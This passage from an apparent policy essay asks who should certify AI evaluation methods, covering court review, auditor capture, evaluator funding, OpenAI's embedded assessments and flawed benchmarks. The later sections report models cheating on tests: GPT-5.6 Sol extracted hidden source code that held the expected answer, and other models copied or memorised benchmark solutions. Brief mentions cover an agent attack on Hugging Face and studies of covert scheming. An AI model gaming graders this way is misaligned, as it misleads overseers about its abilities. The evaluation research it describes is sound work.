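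In May 2025, the committee voted 8–1 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported that the Justice Department sent a 13-page letter predicting "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". Supporters included the American College of Trial Lawyers, which argued in *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* that AI outputs often function like expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

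*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by the committee's chair (Furman, 2026), explains that the committee rewrote the draft in May 2026 but recommended no action on it. The revised version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The accompanying note would have judges consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether its records would let someone reproduce the result, and whether evaluators independent of the developer had access to it. A certifier could adopt these criteria almost unchanged.

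The committee heard from expert panels on 15 October 2026. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that the panelists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project by early November. Without the new rule, a party might still avoid Rule 702 by offering an AI system's output with no expert.

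### When a regulator's test is under review

Courts defer more to a regulator than to a litigant's expert. The leading American case is *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment. Nobody had built a permanent store, so the Commission could not check the assumption against experience. An appeals court found the rule arbitrary, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". It helped that the Commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and explained why that uncertainty did not change its overall judgment.

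If an American regulator adopted the ten-run protocol, a court following *Baltimore Gas* would mainly ask whether the regulator had considered the protocol's error rate and rationally explained why it accepted that rate. It would not ask whether 50 runs would have been better. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended judicial deference to agencies on what ambiguous statutes mean, but courts still defer to them on technical facts. Judges could therefore decide for themselves what an AI law means by a "dangerous capability", then accept the regulator's way of measuring it.

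In the EU, a provider of general-purpose models could challenge a Commission decision in the General Court and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. On complex technical questions, EU judges look for manifest errors in the Commission's view rather than replacing it with their own. But in *Commission v. Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the relevant information, and whether it can support the conclusion. For example, ten accurately recorded attempts could be too few to show that a model's success rate is above a 50% threshold if the result is close to it.

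Courts review fines more closely. Article 101 of the AI Act gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines on providers of general-purpose models, so judges can cancel, reduce or increase them. Judges would still review the finding of a breach under the ordinary standard.

In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although the EU institutions' scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not justify it. But the court held that an institution that departs from such advice must give reasons of at least the same scientific standard. If the AI Office used a method that its own panel had found unfit, the provider could rely on this principle even if the panel's opinion was not binding.

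### Independence and cross-examination

Judges are more independent of AI companies than any other candidate. American federal judges hold office for life and Congress can't cut their pay. Neither a minister nor a developer can dismiss one for rejecting a test. A court can also order a party to hand over transcripts and logs, and penalise a refusal, so it doesn't rely on goodwill for access.

In court, opponents also have a strong incentive to look for flaws. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a lawsuit over a fatal explosion in Houston in which 3M hired an engineer as an expert. The plaintiffs' lawyers found traces of ChatGPT in a release of 14,000 pages the day before they questioned him. He then handed over about 350 pages of chat history, which included a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury awarded $61.5 million and put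 30% of the fault on 3M. The jury might have reached the same verdict without the chats, but a routine inspection of the engineer's firm would probably not have found them.

Courts could apply similar scrutiny to elicitation. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered an expert to disclose her AI prompts because they were part of her methodology. The order is on hold while a district judge reviews it. If the district judge upholds the reasoning, a developer that disputed a capability test could ask to see every prompt the testers used. Baker Botts reports that only a handful of courts have considered which parts of an expert's prompts and AI-related work can enter the record.

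Judges also give reasons in public, and the losing side can appeal. Their rulings bind the parties, so a regulator that lost could not ignore the result the way the Justice Department ignored the forensic science panel.

Neither of these disputes over experts' use of AI required a court to decide whether a test of a model's abilities was valid. A New York court came closer in *Matter of Weber* (2024), after a witness had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a damages calculation. The court asked Copilot the same question about an investment on three computers, received three answers between about $948,000 and $951,000, and concluded that the variation cast doubt on Copilot's reliability. The answers differed by only about 0.3%, however, and the experiment showed how consistent they were but could not show whether any was correct. The court also held that AI-generated evidence should go through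 a hearing before a court admits it.

### What judges know about science

Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the Gatekeepers*, surveyed 400 American state judges about *Daubert*. Most supported having judges screen scientific evidence. But only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that it must be possible to disprove a scientific claim by testing, and only 4% clearly understood error rates, the factor that matters most in the ten-run example. The survey is 25 years old and did not cover federal judges, but its results are a serious objection to letting generalists decide whether a test is valid.

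An experiment published a year earlier supports the same conclusion. Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff gave 144 Florida judges a description of expert evidence and varied whether the underlying study was sound or had a flaw such as a missing control group. The flaws made little difference to whether the judges would admit the evidence.

Later work on federal judges is somewhat more encouraging. The Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, found that judges surveyed in 1998 were more likely to limit or exclude expert testimony than those surveyed in 1991, before *Daubert*. This shows that judges had become stricter, but not that they excluded the right evidence.

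Strict judges can also make mistakes. In *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), a federal appeals court struck down a ban on formaldehyde foam insulation, partly because the agency had estimated the cancer risk from a single study of 240 rats. The court thought the margin of error was large, remarking that 20 more or 20 fewer rats with cancer would have changed the estimate drastically. But 103 of the rats (43%) had developed cancer, and the standard deviation from chance was about 3 percentage points. A difference of 20 rats is more than 8 points, and chance would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time. The court had better objections, including that many of the homes where the agency measured formaldehyde belonged to people who had complained. But a judge who thought 240 rats were too few for this estimate might also reject 240 runs of a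 hacking test, which would be ample for many purposes.

Specialist law clerks and the National Academies' manual on scientific evidence help judges learn, but judges would have few cases from which to learn about AI evaluation. The committee considering Rule 707 was also looking at deepfakes, and only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey said they had dealt with a deepfake. Disputes about capability tests are likely to be even rarer.

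### Slow and inconsistent rulings

*Daubert* went from a first ruling in 1989 through the Supreme Court to a final appeal ruling in 1995. A leading AI laboratory could release dozens of models in that time. A court can grant a temporary order within weeks, but it would then have less time to examine the method. Courts also can't rule on a method until someone brings a case. A test that wrongly clears a dangerous model benefits the model's developer, so nobody may sue until the model has caused harm. Even then, a settlement would end the case without a ruling on the test.

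Changing the rules is slow. Capra, the committee's reporter, writes in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) that the amendment took six years of committee work. He recalls that Eric Lander, who led the work on the 2016 forensic report, asked whether the committee could publish standards for valid forensic testimony in an official note. Capra replied that a note could only accompany an actual amendment. Lander then asked whether the committee could "change a comma" and attach a long note, but its policy ruled this out too. A judge assessing an AI evaluation would likewise have only general factors to work with unless another body supplied detailed criteria.

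The amendment was needed because judges had applied the rule inconsistently. Furman reports that many courts had treated the requirements for admitting an expert as questions for the jury. The Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments* says the change corrects more than two decades of missteps by federal courts. RumbergerKirk's *No Sea Changes to See Here in 2023 Amendment to Rule 702* gives the example of *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan*, in which one side argued that an expert's computer simulation had used the wrong parameters. The appeals court refused to exclude the simulation and left the problem to the jury. A court could do the same if a developer objected to the token budget or network design in a simulated attack.

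Even courts that apply the rule correctly can disagree. Since *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an appeals court may overturn a trial judge's ruling on expert evidence only for an abuse of discretion. Two judges could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same AI test, and an appeals court could uphold both. State courts also use different standards. Illinois still asks whether specialists generally accept a novel scientific method, so a federal court in Chicago could admit an evaluation that a state court there would exclude. The National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) reports that similar inconsistency already occurs with material that one side suspects is AI-generated, where the outcome can depend on how comfortable a judge is with the technology.

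### Secret tests and paid experts

Cross-examination requires disclosure, and some evaluations lose their value once outsiders see them. Developers could train a model on the tasks in a hacking test if those tasks became public exhibits, and publishing a biological weapons test could help an attacker. A judge can allow only lawyers and approved experts to see the material. But part of the judgment might then have to stay secret, so outside scientists could not check the reasoning.

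The parties usually hire the experts who testify, as 3M hired its engineer. In a case about an advanced model, the developer could afford many specialists, while a hospital or a small state regulator might struggle to find one without industry ties. Cross-examination works poorly when only one side has an expert who can spot weak elicitation.

A court can appoint its own experts. In 1996 an American federal judge, Sam Pointer, appointed a panel of four scientists to advise on thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants. The panel reported two years later that the evidence did not support a link between the implants and the diseases the plaintiffs alleged. American judges rarely appoint experts, and the EU courts rarely commission expert opinions, though both have the power to do so. In a case about a capability test, the court would probably turn to AISI, CAISI or one of the few private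 evaluators, and one of them might have written the test.

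## Who pays and appoints the certifier

Every candidate for certifier depends on somebody. Even judges with life tenure rely on experts whom the parties usually pay. Supporters of the different candidates first disagree over this dependence. Those who favour private verifiers fear that ministers will steer a government institute, while those who favour an institute fear that firms dependent on developers' fees will go easy on developers. There is evidence for both fears. A certifier can be captured through fees, access, shared careers or political direction, and no candidate is safe from all four.

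### Four kinds of capture

Any certifier paid by those it judges risks being captured by them. Licensed private verifiers are the most at risk, since a developer that dislikes one firm's conclusions can hire another next time. Accreditors also charge the laboratories they inspect, but the EU allows each member state only one national accreditor and forbids accreditors to compete, so an unhappy laboratory can't easily go elsewhere.

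A developer can also influence an evaluator without paying it, by controlling access to unreleased models. Safety institutes that test under voluntary agreements, such as AISI, are the candidates most exposed to this, but non-profit evaluators are exposed too. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law on registering auditors, recalls evaluators telling her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A developer might give less notice to an evaluator that complained.

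Scientific panels and standards committees are more exposed to conflicts of interest from shared careers, because they recruit from a small field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes an auditing profession for advanced AI, notes that many of the field's experts hold equity in AI companies. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that former employees usually can't sell their shares for some time. A panel member could therefore gain or lose money from a verdict years after leaving the company. A shared outlook is harder to declare on a form than shares are. Specialists who all use the same method to elicit models' abilities may sincerely agree that it is good enough.

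Political direction is the main threat to government institutes and regulators, as ministers showed when they changed the remits of AISI and CAISI. Independent funding doesn't remove that threat. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American financial auditors, is funded by a compulsory levy on listed companies and other market participants. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, appoints the board's members. The Commission removed the board's chairman in June 2021, and the next permanent chair left in July 2025 at the request of the Commission's chairman, both within months of a change of president.

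### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

One field experiment has tested what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Factories with a high potential to pollute in Gujarat, a state in western India, must commission yearly environmental audits from private firms, which they used to choose and pay themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, selected at random.

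For two years, the factories in the treatment group could not pick their auditor. The researchers assigned one at random, a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, and independent technicians repeated about a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the technicians'. The other factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The factories they audited cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear a penalty.

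Some auditors worked in both groups at once. They reported more truthfully under the new rules but still understated pollution under the old ones, so the improvement can't have come from the reform attracting more honest firms.

However, the researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the fee, the repeat measurements or the bonus. A government that copied only the cheapest part would have no reason to expect an 80% fall. Gujarat's auditors also had an accepted way to sample a chimney, but they misreported the results. The trial is therefore direct evidence about private verifiers who run AI tests, but only indirect evidence about a body that decides whether a test is any good.

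### Credit ratings and breast implants

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Investors paid for these judgments until the early 1970s, when the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched several years before Standard & Poor's, which followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's switched, the gap disappeared, and its ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. The switch was not randomised, but the result agrees with the one from Gujarat.

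Much more money was at stake in credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, and later downgraded 83% of those given that rating in 2006. Poor forecasts of house prices, rather than bias, could explain many of those mistakes. Griffin and Tang (2012) offer stronger evidence of bias in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, a study of 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans that banks divide into slices and sell. A leading agency often made the top-rated slice larger than its own model supported. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the deals with its top rating met only its standard for the next rating down.

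That agency had a written method and departed from it. Certifying an AI evaluation method would achieve little if verifiers could adjust the scores afterwards, so certification should require them to record every adjustment and the reason for it.

The French breast-implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse chose and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which certified its quality system. TÜV Rheinland was a notified body, a private firm that an EU country designates to check products such as medical devices before sale. The manufacturer was secretly filling implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women received its products. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit in advance and never inspected the company's business records or tested an implant. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

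In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. A French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The manufacturer had deceived its inspectors, and nobody has shown that fees influenced them. The case is therefore better evidence for surprise checks than for changing who pays. The EU has since made unannounced visits compulsory. Still, a certifier whose customers can leave has little reason to make surprise visits that the law doesn't require.

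### Who pays AI evaluators

METR relies mainly on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding scheme. It refuses payment from AI companies and their employees, so it took no fee for investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, though it used free model credits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit first had two days at OpenAI's offices, and that further invitations brought the total to six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Refusing fees protected METR from one kind of capture, but OpenAI still decided how long the investigators could stay.

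Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, has worked for different kinds of clients for years. In 2024 it reported that AISI had contracted it to write deception evaluations, and that it had also tested a product for OpenAI before release and advised AI laboratories. It now also markets a monitoring tool called Watcher.

Gray Swan, a commercial evaluator, publishes a tracker covering 17 measures of risk. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, the company says that it pays for these public assessments itself and controls their conclusions. It has also built 12 safety tests with Nvidia. In the tracker, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the model most vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, with a 94.3% chance of compromise across 15 attacks. This is some evidence that the partnership hasn't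 inflated Nvidia's scores. Joint development would be a bigger problem if a regulator adopted the 12 tests, because Nvidia would have helped to write tests that it had to pass.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began with Accenture, which has a separate business helping other companies adopt Anthropic's products. NPR found that neither firm mentioned the potential conflict of interest in its press release.

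OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and described agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz's newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms. Transluce, a non-profit, sets out the terms of its own agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
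| Accenture, at Anthropic | Embedded evaluation | Employee-like access; separate business with Anthropic |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which employees they may interview |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards; a test of monitoring is also planned | METR sets priorities within that run, but the scope is narrower than it had proposed |
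| Transluce, at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own evaluations detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no fee; no publication of results on models OpenAI keeps for internal use |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Transluce comes closest to judging evaluation methods, since it will review the scope and quality of tests that OpenAI wrote. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so no public authority will receive an unredacted copy under the agreement.

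Goodfire appears to have the most serious conflict of interest. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in its favour, but it is hard to assess a possible buyer impartially. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work for OpenAI but welcomes the help.

Critics object mainly to the limits on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to interview employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety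 agreement with four firms* reports that the company also presents the pilots as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Because the accord is voluntary, OpenAI could narrow the terms again without breaking any law.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI planned to give at the start. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that, according to Chen, the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff. Neither side has publicly identified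 a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell whose description is fairer. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

Access has not silenced these evaluators. Apollo complained while its staff still depended on OpenAI's cooperation. In November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. The report alarmed people in the field and prompted calls for regulation. These examples count against the strongest version of the capture argument, but we can't tell from them what other evaluators chose not to publish.

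### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also need its staff to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reproduces the company's position that they mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and claimed, without giving details, that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

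The researchers believe OpenAI dismissed them for advocating safety and used the rules on information as a pretext. Korbak wrote that the company had linked his dismissal to his communication with METR, which OpenAI had itself brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He considered talking to METR part of his job. In their letter, the researchers add that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, which draws on the Associated Press.

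Without the evidence from OpenAI's internal investigation, outsiders can't decide between these accounts. The effect on evaluators may be much the same either way, because an employee who knows of a flaw in a test now has reason to wonder whether explaining it to an assessor could get them fired. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved, so employees can't raise concerns privately through Apollo. A law on embedded evaluation would have to protect private conversations like these and specify which secrets an employee may disclose and to whom.

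### Remedies and their weaknesses

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators, including a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the UN's scientific panel, signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that they urged companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that companies admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as their own safety staff. Most of the OpenAI agreements provide less access than this. The letter has no legal force and does not specify who would pay.

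Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants governments to contribute as well. Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding.

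A fund of this kind removes the link between one developer and one evaluator, but the industry would still supply the money. Koivula and Tlaie would ask the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, to convene the founding members and provide the first contributions. Their fund would also keep a list of approved evaluation methods, drawn up with advice from industry and others, so the body that pays evaluators would also certify their methods. A compulsory levy would at least stop a company from leaving after a bad result, but industry might still keep some influence. For example, drug companies' fees cover about two-thirds of the FDA's budget for reviewing human medicines, and Congress renews the scheme every five years after the agency negotiates performance goals with the industry.

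Having a third party assign the evaluator stops developers from shopping for a lenient one. The idea has met political resistance. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to complex securities, but the final law required a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never created the board. In AI, assignment is also hard because there are few evaluators. A random draw from a few dozen organisations might pick one that can't test for biological risks, and a veto like OpenAI's over Transluce's staff would let the developer undo the choice.

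Retesting would deter dishonest verifiers if the penalty were large enough. Suppose a lenient report brings a verifier $500,000 in further business, and a regulator retests one model in five. A verifier that cared only about money would stay honest if losing its licence cost it more than $500,000 ÷ 0.2 = $2.5 million. If the retest exposed leniency only half the time, the loss would have to exceed $5 million.

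AI results are harder to check than smoke because they vary more by chance, and luck could explain a gap as wide as the one between Mythos Preview's two scores. With 50 attempts each, 15 completions against 30 would give a p-value of about 0.005, but the second set of runs could use another 5 billion tokens. A regulator could also look for the pattern that exposed Gujarat's auditors, an excess of results just inside the limit. If five completions in ten attempts trigger a duty, honest verifiers should report four roughly as often as five, unless models' true abilities cluster on one side. Among 25 reports of either four or five completions, 20 or more fours would occur by chance only about once in 500 times. This check uses no tokens, but the regulator must receive every report.

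Bans on consulting address a conflict that assignment and pooled fees can miss, which arises when an auditor sells other services to the company it audits. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal, and in 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends similar restrictions, along with public registers of conflicts, a waiting period before staff move between auditor and company, and limits on how much an auditor may earn from one client. These rules would cover Accenture's double role, but they would shrink an already small pool of evaluators and would not address the position of an organisation like METR, which depends on access instead of fees.

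Publication rights cost little and make the other remedies easier to enforce. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from Apollo, or cut it from final reports, merely because it was unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a cut affects its conclusions, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Readers could know that something is missing without being able to judge how much it matters. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work, which would catch more mistakes than a right to object to redactions.

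### Remedies for a certifier of methods

An auditor judges one company at a time, and that company gains from a lenient report, whereas approval of an evaluation method affects every developer whose models the law covers. Developers may all prefer a test that understates what models can do, or they may disagree, since a company whose models fall below the threshold may welcome a strict test that puts its rivals above it. Assigning reviewers at random offers little protection in either case, because any reviewer would face the same lobbying. Rotating reviewers has the same limit, though it would at least keep one person's habits from becoming the standard.

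Unless elicitation is in doubt, a certifier of methods can work on released models and has little need to read a company's private messages. It can therefore have much broader publication rights than an auditor. It could publish the validation data, error rates, its reasons and any dissent, and withhold only tasks that would help an attacker or that developers could train on.

Repeat checks carry over best to AI evaluation. A second team could repeat the whole validation study on a released model, without the developer's permission, before the method gained legal force. The certifier should commission the repeat study from people who did not write the test, and pay them the same whatever they find. Repeating the study would cost far more per method than inspecting documents, but one approval would serve many evaluations.

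The certifier should be funded by a compulsory levy, at a rate the legislature fixes for several years, paid through an agency with no say over which methods pass. Auditing every developer may take hundreds of people, but certifying methods would take far fewer, so the certifier could more easily ban its staff from writing, selling or consulting on the tests it reviews and still find enough qualified people. Outside specialists who had worked on a test could give evidence about it but take no part in the decision.

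Appointments need protection separate from funding, because the Securities and Exchange Commission easily replaced the heads of a board whose funding was secure. Staggered terms and shared nominations would help, as they would on a scientific panel, and so would a rule that nobody can remove a member without publishing a legally recognised reason. These measures would not prevent AI specialists from sharing the same outlook, and the most direct way to address that is to give some seats to experts in measurement and statistics who have never worked in AI.

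## Who finds out that a test is unfit, and how fast

A certifier with secure funding and protected members could still approve a bad test, so supporters of the different candidates also disagree about who can find a flaw, and how quickly. Those who favour safety institutes or private verifiers argue that only people who build and run tests know how tests go wrong, while those who favour scientific panels think outside experts can judge the evidence. Several prominent AI tests have turned out to be flawed since 2024, and their histories show who noticed and how long it took.

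### Two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures whether a model can fix real bugs reported in 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model reads the bug report and the code and writes a change to the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. In August 2024 OpenAI released a cleaner subset, SWE-bench Verified. Three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Developers then routinely quoted scores on it when they released leading models.

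Academics were the first to report serious flaws. In October 2024, Aleithan and colleagues checked 251 patches that had passed the original benchmark's tests and found that in about a third of cases, the bug report already contained the solution (*SWE-Bench+*, 2024). In March 2025, Wang and colleagues pointed out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) that grading for the Verified subset runs only the test files that the original fix modified, so a patch that breaks something else can pass. They estimated that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, according to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026). In June 2025, *UTBoost* (2025) reported 169 wrong patches that the official grading had accepted. Correcting the errors changed 11 of the 45 positions on the leaderboard.

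OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, 18 months after it released the subset, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4% had faulty tests or descriptions. One test required a function name that was not in the problem description, so a correct patch that used another name failed. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce parts of some fixes or problem descriptions from memory.

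The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole set. If nobody could solve those 82 without having seen the answers, the highest score anyone could get honestly was 83.6%. The best reported score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so some of the apparent slowdown in progress may have come from the benchmark.

OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that rejected good patches and unlikely to find tests that accepted bad ones. Academics had mostly found the second kind of fault in the same benchmark. In March 2026, Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote plausible but wrong patches and strengthened the tests to catch them (*SWE-ABS*, 2026). About one in five of the previously accepted patches from the top 30 systems then failed. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

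SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, but they also come from the histories of software projects. The day after OpenAI recommended it, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random problems, done partly with Anthropic's Claude. It found that many tests barely checked the feature in question. One required the wrong behaviour, because the benchmark had copied a project's tests from before the project corrected its own mistake. A commenter who had audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the problems were unsolvable, and had raised this with the maintainers without getting a reply.

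OpenAI published its own audit in July. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation, five months after making it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding some models copying solutions from the projects' histories.

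The scores should have raised suspicion. Not counting tasks whose main fault was a lenient test, 23% to 25% of the benchmark's tasks had tests that could reject a sound solution. A model that failed all of these could score at most about 77%, yet the best score had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some models may have guessed what the hidden tests required, but copying would also explain scores above that limit.

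### Hard mathematics and long tasks

The research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, in November 2024. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews had found errors in about one problem in 20. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gave an original estimate of 7% and mentioned uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems.

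Epoch then used AI models to help review the whole set. In May 2026 it announced in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human reviewers checked the flags, Epoch released a second version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. It took 19 months to discover that the error rate was about six times the first estimate. Epoch also corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part.

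METR's case is different, because the test became unfit when a particular model took it. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using a suite of software tasks it had introduced in January. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same supporting software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

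| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. The suite was also close to its limit, since only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

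Suppose a law required safeguards for models with a time horizon of 40 hours or more. On these estimates, GPT-5.6 Sol would not need safeguards under METR's usual rule but would under either of the others. Repeating the test would not resolve this, because the disagreement is about what should count as success. The certifier would have to choose a rule beforehand that suits the law's purpose. A model that breaks into the grading software has failed the programming task, but under a law on hacking the break-in might count as evidence of the relevant skill.

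### Whether the builders were first

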